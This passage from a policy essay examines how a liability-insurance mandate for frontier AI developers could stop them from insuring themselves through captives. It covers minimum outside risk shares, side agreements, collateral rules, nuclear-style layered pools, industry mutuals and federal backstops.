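The rating requirement would keep out badly funded insurers, but it would not stop a rich developer from insuring itself through a well-funded captive. BP's captive had an A+ rating even though the BP group bore every loss the captive paid.

### A minimum share for outsiders

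A law could address fronting by requiring companies unrelated to the developer to bear a minimum share of every claim. If the minimum were 25%, they would bear up to $500 million of a $2 billion policy, which is about what Trout thinks the market would supply. A precaution that cut expected claims by $20 million a year would save them $5 million a year, enough to pay for some inspection.

The law would have to require the insurer to pay a quarter of every dollar of claims. If the insurer could choose which quarter of the risk to keep, it might keep only the last $500 million. It would then pay nothing towards a $1 billion claim, instead of $250 million. The law would also have to stop the insurer from taking collateral or a guarantee from the developer for its own share, because the developer would then still bear that risk.

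Regulators would also need to trace the risk to its final holder, because each contract in a chain might look harmless by itself. For example, an insurer could pass its 25% to a reinsurer, which could pass it to the developer's captive.

The same test would also work for cells and token outside owners, because it depends on who loses money, not on who owns the insurer. Outsiders bear none of the loss in the cell example and 5% in the captive example, so both would fail. The outside investor's share would count only if the investor could actually lose money, which would not be the case if the developer had promised to buy back the investor's shares at their original price.

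The IRS's 2025 reporting rules for small captives use an ownership test instead. A captive with a 5% outside owner would still fall under them, because insiders would own far more than the 20% threshold. But the same kind of test in an AI mandate would also catch a mutual, because the businesses it insures own all of it, even if other members bore most of each member's losses.

A credit rating for a whole cell company may be a poor measure of the cell that issued the policy, so regulators should apply the rating and capital requirements to the cell itself. Vermont's commissioner can already require outside backing for a cell's policy.

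### Contracts that return the loss

California requires workers' compensation insurers to file side agreements. An AI mandate could copy this rule and apply it to every contract between the developer's group and the insurer's group.

Lawmakers could give insurers a reason to report side agreements by making unfiled ones unenforceable. Suppose a developer secretly promises to repay its insurer for any claim on a $2 billion policy. If that promise is void and a disaster uses up the full policy, the insurer loses $2 billion. An insurer that knew this would probably insist on filing the agreement or refuse to sign it. California's Shasta Linen ruling similarly left an insurer with losses it had tried to pass back to its customer.

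The developer might still honour a void promise, perhaps to keep its insurer. Penalties for the executives who signed it would make that less likely.

An insurer can also return a loss to the developer through future premiums. After paying a $2 billion claim, it could charge the developer an extra $400 million a year for five years and recover the whole amount. Ordinary insurers also raise prices after a claim, but their customers can leave. If the developer has committed to keep the policy and pay the higher premiums, the policy works more like a loan. A regulator should look closely at any long contract in which past claims determine the price.

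### Keeping the captive's share safe

A 25% minimum could still leave a captive responsible for $1.5 billion. Victims would need that money to be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

An unrelated trustee could hold it as collateral, as in the trusts that back Lyft's policies. The collateral should not include shares in the developer, and probably not shares in chip suppliers or other AI companies, because a disaster at one developer could reduce the value of all of them.

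If lawmakers also accepted letters of credit, they could require them to come from an approved bank, as Vermont does. Because of the Vesttoo forgeries, they could also have the regulator confirm each letter with that bank.

A ban on loan-backs would be simpler than judging each loan. Vermont's solvency test for transfers out of a cell may be too weak for catastrophe cover. Before a disaster, a captive owes very little, so it might lend most of its money to its parent and still appear solvent. The ban should also cover premiums that the parent has not paid, since in Steward's case these did as much harm as a loan.

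If the captive buys reinsurance and then fails, the reinsurers' money may go to the captive's liquidator instead of the victims. Some compulsory insurance laws let victims claim directly from an insurer, and an AI mandate could extend this right to reinsurers. The law would also need to state that a reinsurer that has paid victims does not owe the captive the same money.

Finally, outside insurers should have to pay their own layer even if the captive below them has not paid in full. Steward's and Prospect's outside insurers have refused to do this. Under the rule, outside insurers would owe only what they had agreed to cover, not the captive's shortfall.

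### How nuclear insurance is layered

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a model for insuring catastrophes too large for one insurer. It divides the cost of a nuclear accident in the United States into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $15 billion, or $158 million per reactor |
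| Surcharge, if the first two layers are not enough | The same operators | About $750 million, or $7.9 million per reactor |

American Nuclear Insurers, a company through which many insurers share the risk, provides the first layer of nuclear liability insurance. The law requires operators to buy as much as private insurers offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023), which raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million.

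Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. Each can owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023). All 95 reactors would therefore supply about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. According to the Commission, a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims before payments exceed 15% of the fund. This should help people whose injuries are discovered late.

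The Congressional Research Service describes the second layer as a "self-insurance system" for the industry, but unlike a pure captive, it spreads large losses across all the operators. If an accident costs $5.5 billion, the insurer pays the first $500 million and the operators divide the other $5 billion, or about $53 million per reactor. An operator with one reactor pays about 1% of that $5 billion, even if it caused the accident.

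The industry's liability stops at about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* assigns losses above the industry's layer to the government. The same report finds that the scheme has made the government a modest profit so far.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends similar rules for AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault and up to a cap. Making only developers liable would let insurers concentrate their capital on covering them instead of spreading it among suppliers and customers. The cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful.

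The AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost than the nuclear industry does. To raise $15 billion from five frontier developers, each would have to promise $3 billion, about 19 times what a nuclear operator owes per reactor. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, a fifth of the money would be lost. Customers and investors might also leave the other four just as their payments came due. An AI version of the nuclear scheme should therefore collect a good part of the money in advance.

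### Is an industry mutual just a shared captive?

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual for frontier developers. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three work for the same AI insurance firm.

Such a mutual would be a captive in the ordinary sense, because the businesses it insures would own it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which also supports the idea, calls it "a group captive". It could still transfer risk. If five developers contributed equally and one caused a $2 billion loss, that developer would bear $400 million and its four competitors would bear $1.6 billion.

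A mutual dominated by one member would transfer less of that member's risk. A developer that supplied 60% of the mutual's money would bear $1.2 billion of its own $2 billion loss and might also control the board. Trout argues that a mutual is more independent than a pure captive because no single policyholder controls it, but whether one can depends on the mutual's rules. A mandate could cap each member's share of the votes and funding.

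The mutual's members would have a strong reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. They also understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and Trout suggests they could lend engineers to the mutual. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, so premiums should be lower than an ordinary insurer's.

The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. The institute once took unheeded warnings to a utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer (Trout, citing a book on nuclear safety).

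The nuclear mutual is weaker evidence on compensating victims because, as Trout notes, American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on cover for harm to third parties, so the mutual must sell other kinds. The second Price-Anderson layer is a closer precedent for developers paying one another's victims.

AI developers are also direct competitors, unlike many electric utilities. One might use the mutual to impose costly conditions on a rival, or refuse to show its models to engineers from another company. The five members might also all underestimate the chance of a disaster and agree on a premium that is much too low. An outside reinsurer with a substantial share of the risk would provide a second opinion, and the nuclear mutual already works with traditional insurers and reinsurers.

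Developers might need encouragement to cooperate. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI companies share the liability that a bankrupt competitor cannot pay. This could lead them to form mutuals, as many of the largest US law firms have done. Trout thinks the government could help just by signalling that it would not oppose the mutual. Federal law already protects insurers from many antitrust claims, but not if they organise a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a newcomer, though it might still set an entry price the newcomer could not afford.

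### Compulsory pools and government backstops

If developers do not form a mutual, Trout wants the government to threaten to make ordinary insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association. This is a pool in which each insurer takes a share of a risk that none wants to cover alone. If 40 insurers each took $50 million of the risk, the pool could offer $2 billion in coverage. American Nuclear Insurers began in much the same way.

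A pool would transfer risk more clearly than a mutual because it would bring in capital from outside the AI industry. Trout still ranks it second because he expects higher premiums and less spending on safety. Each insurer's $50 million share in the example equals the highest limit that specialist AI policies now offer, and one disaster would hit all 40 insurers at once.

Neither a pool nor a mutual could pay for the largest catastrophes. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events.

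CSIS also wants a federal backstop. It suggests that private money cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool in the low tens of billions cover the next layer, and the government cover losses above that. It prefers this model to the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which in practice works as a subsidy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that the terrorism programme has made its beneficiaries less careful.

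CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but gather data on AI losses before setting its terms. The law would have to specify in advance which failures qualify and who decides. A dispute over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack involved about $1.4 billion and was not settled until January 2024. Victims of an AI disaster could face a similar wait if the definition were vague.

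Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect the market to develop by itself, as it did for cyber risks. Even if they are right, a federal backstop could make developers and insurers less careful long before anyone collected money from it, so CSIS is too optimistic when it replies that the backstop would then go unused and cost nothing. Charging developers and insurers for the protection would help. The government could also demand better security in return and give insurers summaries of its classified tests of AI models.

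The terrorism programme's loss estimates are worth copying. Each year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses in an imagined attack, and all but the smallest have had to answer since 2017, AI Frontiers reports. In part of the 2026 exercise, a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia. A regulator could give captives, mutuals and outside insurers the same AI disaster scenario and look for suspiciously low estimates.

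Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors who are not insurers. Investors put cash into a trust and earn a high return, but lose some or all of the cash if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends such bonds for risks that insurers will not cover. The money is safe if the developer goes bankrupt, but it is expensive. Bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that there is no agreed measure of AI harm that could trigger payment. A badly chosen trigger could leave victims with nothing after a disaster.

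### Should a captive be allowed to pay first?

If outside insurers will supply only $500 million of cover, a complete ban on captives may waste some of it on losses that a rich developer could easily pay itself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* favours letting captives or mutual pools keep routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones, as energy companies' captives do.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, and a precaution would halve that chance. If its captive pays the first $500 million and outside insurers pay the rest, the precaution saves the outside insurers $7.5 million a year in expected claims and the captive $2.5 million, so both have a reason to want it. If the outside insurers pay the first $500 million and the captive pays the remaining $1.5 billion, the outside insurers save only $2.5 million. Victims would also depend on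 the captive for three times as much money.

A captive therefore fits best in the first layer, provided it holds the full $500 million where its parent can't access it. Lawmakers would need to make an exception to the 25% rule, because the captive would bear all of any claim below that amount. That seems reasonable if the mandate is meant for catastrophes.

Ordinary insurers might provide the next $500 million of cover and a mutual the last $1 billion. Until a mutual existed, lawmakers could follow the Price-Anderson rule and require only as much outside cover as was available on reasonable terms. Victims of a large disaster would have less protection at first, but developers could keep working and the requirement could rise as the market grew.

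A law based on the nuclear model should state who may provide the first layer. CSIS calls that layer a "private retention", a term that usually means the customer's own share of a loss. In the nuclear scheme, an outside insurer provides it. If a law used CSIS's wording, a developer could read it as permission to use its captive, even if lawmakers had wanted an outside insurer.

Most smaller developers couldn't lock up $500 million in a captive, so they would have to buy outside cover for the first layer too. Requiring less cover from them would lower the cost but leave less money for victims if a small company built a dangerous model. The nuclear scheme deals with a similar problem for small reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society, it combines private funding for reactors below 100 megawatts with a federal promise to cover up to $500 million. A similar promise for small AI developers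 would protect victims and preserve competition. But taxpayers would carry the risk, so the government would need to inspect those developers as closely as a private insurer would.
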